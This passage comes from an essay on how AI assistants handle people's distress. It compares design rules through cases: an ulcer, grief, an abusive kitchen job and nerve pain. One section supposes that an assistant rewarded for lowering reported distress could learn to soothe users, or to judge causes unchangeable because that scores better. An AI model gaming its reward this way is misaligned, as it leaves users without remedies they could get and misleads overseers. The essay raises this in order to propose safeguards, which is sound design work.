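A defender of *Attitudes first*, the argument's strong conclusion, could say that an untreated ulcer will make the student suffer more later, so a far-sighted assistant would send her to a doctor. But in the numerical model, a patient who had become more accepting still scored low for suffering as her illness worsened, so treatment might improve the score little, even in the long run. The defender has a better answer about the mother, which is that the assistant should change how she takes her grief, so that she stops fighting it, and leave her love for her daughter alone. A good therapist would do the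 same, but the assistant would get the same score if the mother went numb.

The defender might add that a calmer cook would find it easier to leave, much as the Mexican women with a therapy app became more likely to attend psychotherapy. But that app didn't put attitudes first, because it also helped with actions.

*On request* respects people's choices but depends on what they know. The man with nerve pain can't ask for something he has never heard of. A defender can allow the assistant to mention acceptance and wait for a yes, but the assistant then needs another principle for deciding whom to tell and when. If the student asks only to stop thinking about her stomach, the assistant should tell her that ulcers are often curable before helping her relax. This is close to OpenAI's position, which combines doing what people ask with showing them what they may have overlooked.

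The cook's case is harder because he may know all the facts and still ask only for help to stop shaking before his shifts. Someone defending his choice would say that he understands the kitchen better than any assistant does and may need the wages until spring. That is a good reason to help him tonight, but not to assume from his request that he wants to stay.

*Causes first* handles the student and the cook better, but it has trouble with the mother. Nobody can bring her daughter back, so an assistant following the rule would go straight to working on her attitude, as it would with the nerve pain. But her distress responds to a real loss, and she may want only to talk about her daughter. A defender can amend the rule so that the assistant also asks whether the distress is fitting and, if it is, leaves it alone unless she wants it to ease.

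The word "first" is also a problem. If the student is too frightened to see a doctor, helping her tolerate the fear may be the quickest way to get her ulcer treated. The defender can sensibly count the fear as a cause of her untreated illness, but that makes the line between causes and attitudes less clear. Patients waiting for surgery, like those in the Barcelona trial, also shouldn't have to go without relief until the operation.

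*Information only* is the best guard against an assistant that soothes people because it scores well for doing so. On a strict reading, though, the assistant could only give the man with nerve pain information, when he needs weeks of practice. A defender of the rule should say that it governs what the assistant is trained to achieve, and still allows it to guide an exercise he has chosen. On the defender's reading, the assistant can also comfort the mother without trying to change how she grieves. It should mention acceptance to the cook only alongside ways to complain or leave, since information about acceptance alone could sound like advice to put up with the chef.

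To follow this rule, developers would have to leave attitudes out of the score and also test whether the system has learned to soothe users, since training on users' ratings could teach it to do so anyway.

### Who decides that nothing can be done

Everything in *Causes first* depends on the judgement that a cause can't be changed. If the assistant makes that judgement and is rewarded in training for reducing distress, it has an incentive to judge causes unchangeable, because it is then allowed to work on the person's attitude, which is easier. Even if the assistant doesn't intend this, training could reinforce slightly pessimistic accounts of waiting lists because they led to better scores.

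The organisation paying for the assistant may have the same interest. An insurer saves money when a patient stops looking for treatment, and an employer saves money when a worker stops asking for lighter duties. A company that sells treatments has the opposite interest, and its assistant might never tell a patient that their pain is incurable.

Scoring harm badly can make an assistant give up too soon on a cause that can be changed. Let *p* be the chance that a cause can be changed, *L* the harm of giving up on one that can, and *c* the burden of looking further. If looking would find the remedy, the assistant should keep looking whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *L* is 50 and *c* is 2, so looking is worthwhile when *p* is above 4%. If the assistant counts only the distress that people report, and people who have learned acceptance report little,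 *L* might appear to be 5. The threshold then rises to 40%, and the assistant gives up on a cause that has a 20% chance of being changed.

No single outsider can judge every case. A doctor can say whether an ulcer is treatable, but a union representative or labour inspector would be more help with the kitchen. Only the cook can decide whether a possible change is worth the trouble it would bring him. He might think a complaint would succeed but prefer to find another job first. An assistant should record that as his choice, not as a finding that the chef can't be stopped. Any verdict that nothing can be done should come with a date for checking it again.

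Developers could keep the assistant's judgement of whether the cause of someone's distress can be changed out of its reward, and have independent advisers review a sample of conversations in which it treated a cause as fixed. Most people who write to an assistant late at night have no adviser to consult, but the assistant can tell them what it doesn't know, say who might know, and help them sleep in the meantime. It needs to decide whether the cause can be changed only before it stops looking for a remedy, and it can keep looking while it offers an exercise to get someone through the night.
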